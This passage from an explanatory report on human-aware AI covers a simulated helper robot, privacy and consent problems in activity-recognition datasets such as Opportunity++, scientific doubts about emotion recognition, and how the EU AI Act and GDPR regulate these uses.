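Dirty dishes lower the desirability of the kitchen to 0.6, so cleaning them scores 0.4. For future problems, the system scores actions by how undesirable the predicted situation is. Being outside in hail has a desirability of 0, so a warning that would prevent it can score 1.

Buyukgoz and colleagues ran the same hiking scenario with three versions of the system. Using intentions alone, the robot fetched the water bottle and told the person they were ready to leave, although bad weather was coming. Using predictions alone, it dealt with the dishes and warned about the hail but didn't help pack. The combined version fetched the bottle and then gave the warning.

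The combined version chose the bottle over the dishes because the bottle scored 0.5 and the dishes scored 0.4. If the researchers had rated dirty dishes at 0.4 instead of 0.6, the robot would have cleaned up first. They set these values by hand, and people would presumably disagree about them.

The experiment was a simulation with typed input and no participants. It shows that the two parts can work together in one scenario, but not that people would find the robot helpful. The system also received a correct description of every action, so the experiment did not test how it handles perception errors. *A Distributed Multi-Modal Sensing Approach for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) addresses the step of recognising actions, for people and robots working together in real time. Buyukgoz and colleagues planned to continue with a real Pepper robot and a user study in a home. Deciding when to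 step in remains difficult, and was the clearest weakness of the much newer models that Hu and colleagues tested in 2026.

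## What privacy and ethical problems does such perception raise?

Systems that perceive people need detailed recordings of natural behaviour, which are hard to make without invading someone's privacy. In the 2019 plan, Crowley and Lukowicz noted that cameras affect people's behaviour and that ethical reasons sometimes rule out recording altogether, in which case researchers have to imitate everyday situations in a laboratory. Secret filming would capture natural behaviour, but the people filmed could not consent.

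Even people who agree to a recording can't foresee all its uses. Someone who takes part in a study of breakfast routines hasn't necessarily agreed to a later search for early signs of Parkinson's disease. Crowley and Lukowicz noted that informed consent may limit researchers' ability to go back to a video and label new things in it. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, many guidelines exempt research that reuses existing datasets, so an ethics committee may never see the new study.

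The lab at the University of Sussex committed to looking for principles, guidelines or checklists for assessing the ethics of "computational behaviour science", the study of behaviour with sensors and AI. It is unclear whether the lab published any. *Towards Standardized Dataset Creation for Human Activity Recognition* (2026) offers a detailed checklist for building activity recognition datasets, but its main purpose is to make them more consistent and reusable.

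RatSWD, a German advisory council on research data, gives more direct advice on privacy. It recommends that researchers who collect sensor data make the data coarser, distort voices, collect no more than they need, and let participants edit or delete their recordings. Letting participants edit or delete recordings would affect activity recognition little, but coarser data could seriously impair it, since single-hand actions in Opportunity++ last less than a second on average. If researchers kept one averaged reading per second, most of these actions would disappear.

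### What Opportunity++ hides and what it reveals

Ciliberto and colleagues automatically blurred the faces in the Opportunity++ videos. They located each face from the person's neck, because the pose-tracking software gave the highest confidence scores for that point. They then divided a 15-by-15-pixel area over the face into a 3-by-3 grid of blocks and replaced the pixels in each block with their average colour.

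Nine squares are too few to show the eyes, the mouth or an expression. Someone could try to recover detail by combining many frames, since the grid covers slightly different parts of the face in each one, but the faces were tiny to begin with.

A bigger weakness is that the software has to find the neck in every frame. Six hours of video at 10 frames a second contain 216,000 frames, so a 0.1% failure rate would leave a face uncovered in about 216. Even when it finds the neck, the software may miss the face, which isn't directly above the neck when someone bends over a dishwasher or lies in a deckchair. Ciliberto and colleagues do not explain how they handled such postures or report a manual check.

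Pixelation also makes the videos useless for studying facial expressions, which were among the signals that the network's partners wanted machines to read. The released pose data still provide some information about attention, because they include the positions of the nose, eyes and ears, from which researchers can roughly estimate where a person's head is pointing.

The videos still show people's build, clothes and movements, and the pose data include everyone in view, even bystanders. Ciliberto and colleagues released this material more than a decade after the recordings. The participants may well have agreed to the release, but the published description contains nothing about their consent or the bystanders'.

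Movement alone can be enough to identify someone. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion Data*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) studied 55,541 players of Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice blocks in time to music. They trained a model on five minutes of data per player, using only head and hand movements, and tested it on new recordings. The model identified the correct player from the whole group 94% of the time with 100 seconds of movement, and 73% of the time with 10 seconds.

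These results don't carry over directly to Opportunity++. The players all performed the same kind of task, and their equipment tracked them precisely, whereas the pose data come from low-resolution video. But the dataset also contains readings from 19 motion sensors on each participant's body, far more than the three tracked points in the game. To identify a participant by name, an attacker would need another recording of them labelled with their name. Such recordings were rare in 2010, but many people now share movement data with the makers of their watches, headsets and fitness apps.

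Ciliberto and colleagues proposed a way to label video without showing it to the annotators. Software would use pose or motion-sensor data to animate a virtual body, and annotators would watch that instead. They reported that in early work from 2016, people were surprisingly good at recognising characteristic activities from such a model.

This would protect participants' privacy, because annotators would no longer see their faces, homes or visitors. If body-worn sensors recorded the movements, nobody would need to film participants, who might then behave more naturally. However, annotators would also no longer see the objects being used. Opportunity++ has separate labels for the cheese knife and the salami knife, but a moving arm looks much the same with either. The sensors attached to these objects could show which one was used, but few homes have cutlery with sensors.

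The virtual body also does little to prevent identification, because it moves like the real person. Researchers could remove some clues by giving every virtual body the same height and limb lengths, but a person's characteristic rhythm or way of reaching would remain. Smoothing out those traits could also remove the differences between activities.

### Can machines perceive emotions?

In the 2019 plan, Crowley and Lukowicz assumed that signs such as facial expressions and heart rate reveal emotions. The best-known objection came out the same year in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, a review of research on facial movements. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) agreed that people smile when happy or scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But they found that the way people express emotions varies a great deal between cultures and situations, and even between people in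 the same situation. People also scowl when they are concentrating or have a stomach ache.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose that people scowl in 30% of angry moments and in 10% of other moments, and that an office worker is angry 5% of the time. When the worker scowls, the probability of anger is:

P(angry | scowl) = (0.05 × 0.30) / (0.05 × 0.30 + 0.95 × 0.10) ≈ 0.14

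About six out of seven scowls would be false alarms, even though scowling is three times as likely when the worker is angry.

Bodily reactions such as heart rate and sweating have a similar problem. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) combined 202 laboratory studies of these reactions and found that emotions changed the measurements, but the patterns didn't clearly distinguish one emotion from another.

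Supporters of multimodal perception can reply that nobody should rely on a scowl alone. If a raised voice is also three times as likely when people are angry as when they are not, and is independent of the scowl, hearing one raises the probability that the worker is angry from 14% to 32%. If the system also knows that the worker is in an argument, and half of people in arguments are angry, the probability rises to 90%.

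Adding modalities helps in practice, though less than this example suggests. D'Mello and Kory (2015) reviewed 90 systems that detect emotions from several modalities, and 85% were more accurate than their best single-modality version. The average improvement was 12.7% for systems trained on acted emotions, but only 4.6% for those trained on natural ones. These systems are old, but the gap is a good reason to distrust results based on acted emotions.

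The evidence on context is more mixed. Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021) studied photographs of professional actors who had responded to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only fear, happiness and surprise, out of 13 kinds of emotion, with even moderate consistency. Participants also judged the same faces differently once they knew the scenario. People evidently use context, but this finding doesn't show that context leads them to the right answer.

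Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. They found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in particular contexts, such as weddings or sports, and that these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that expressions aren't arbitrary, but the researchers didn't ask the people in the videos what they felt.

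The same gap affects many tests of emotion recognition, in which onlookers decide the correct answer, so a system can agree with them and share their mistakes. Context can make this worse, because the system may report how people usually feel in a situation. In the example, a calm person with a loud voice and a habit of scowling would also get a 90% probability of anger during an argument. Several modalities and good context can support a cautious guess about what someone feels, but the evidence doesn't justify treating that guess as a measurement.

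### What EU law prohibits

The EU has banned emotion recognition at work, a use that the network's plan left open. When HumanE-AI-Net began in 2020, the EU had no general law on AI. The Commission's first proposal for one, in 2021, did not include this ban, according to Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace under the AI Act* (2025). The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, included it. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

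Article 5(1)(f), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, prohibits selling or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. An explanatory passage in the Act, which the consultancy DATUREX reproduces, bases the ban on the intrusiveness of these systems and the imbalance of power between employers and workers or schools and students. It lists therapy as an example of a permitted medical use. It also contains doubts about the reliability of emotion recognition, on much the same grounds as Barrett and colleagues.

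The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*. The Act defines biometric data as data derived from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial images. The ban therefore applies to software that detects anger in a voice, but not to software that detects it in the wording of an email. Tiredness and pain don't count as emotions, so an employer may use a system that detects drowsy drivers.

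It is less clear whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that inferring intentions seems to be allowed. However, the law firm Freshfields includes intentions in its summary of the Commission's guidelines on the ban. Those guidelines aren't binding, so a court may have to decide.

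According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities had not announced any action to enforce the Act's prohibitions by early 2026, a year after they took effect.

### Rules for other uses, and for research

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is legal but classed as "high-risk". *Sistemi UI za biometrično kategorizacijo in prepoznavanje čustev*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives the example of a system that infers a video game player's feelings from a recording of their face. Providers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

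These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and other uses on the same list. The main reason was that the technical standards companies need to follow the law were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, according to the updated edition of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

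Because of the sixteen-month delay, a company could launch an emotion recognition product in November 2027 and keep selling the same design indefinitely without meeting the new requirements. High-risk systems already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if their design changes significantly, or by August 2030 if they are meant for use by public authorities.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, whether the system works live or analyses recordings later. This rule doesn't require them to explain the system's purpose, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Fines for breaking it can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

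According to the text reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It also exempts systems built and used solely for scientific research. The Act therefore doesn't cover recording volunteers in a laboratory kitchen, as in Opportunity++. A company that tests a future product in people's homes can't rely on the exemption for product development.

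Neither exemption affects the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify a person. Organisations may process such data only on specific grounds, such as explicit consent or scientific research with legal safeguards. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because workers may not feel free to refuse.

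The legal protection of a recording therefore depends heavily on why it is processed. A recording of someone walking around a kitchen is ordinary personal data if researchers use it to recognise walking. It becomes specially protected if they use it to identify the person or to look for signs of an illness. Removing names and faces takes a recording outside the GDPR only if nobody is reasonably likely to identify the person by other means. Given the results of Nair and colleagues, researchers should not readily assume that detailed movement data meets this condition.

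Most of the theme's aims remain legal under these rules, but the setting makes a large difference:

| Use | Legal position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A watch recognises its wearer's activities | Allowed, subject to the GDPR |
| A robot infers a person's goal from the objects they pick up | Allowed, and probably not emotion recognition if it uses no biometric data |
| An employer uses activity recognition to evaluate workers | Allowed if it meets the GDPR and employment law; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
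| A care provider's robot estimates a client's mood from face and voice | Allowed if the provider informs people and meets the GDPR; high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| A school or employer estimates mood from face and voice | Prohibited, except for medical or safety reasons |

The network's partners hoped to build systems that would understand a whole social situation, such as a family sitting down to dinner. Such systems would inevitably perceive people who never chose to use them. The duty to inform only partly protects those people, since it doesn't apply to private individuals who use AI for personal purposes. A care provider would have to tell a client's visitors that its robot was estimating their emotions, but someone who had bought the same robot for their own home would not.
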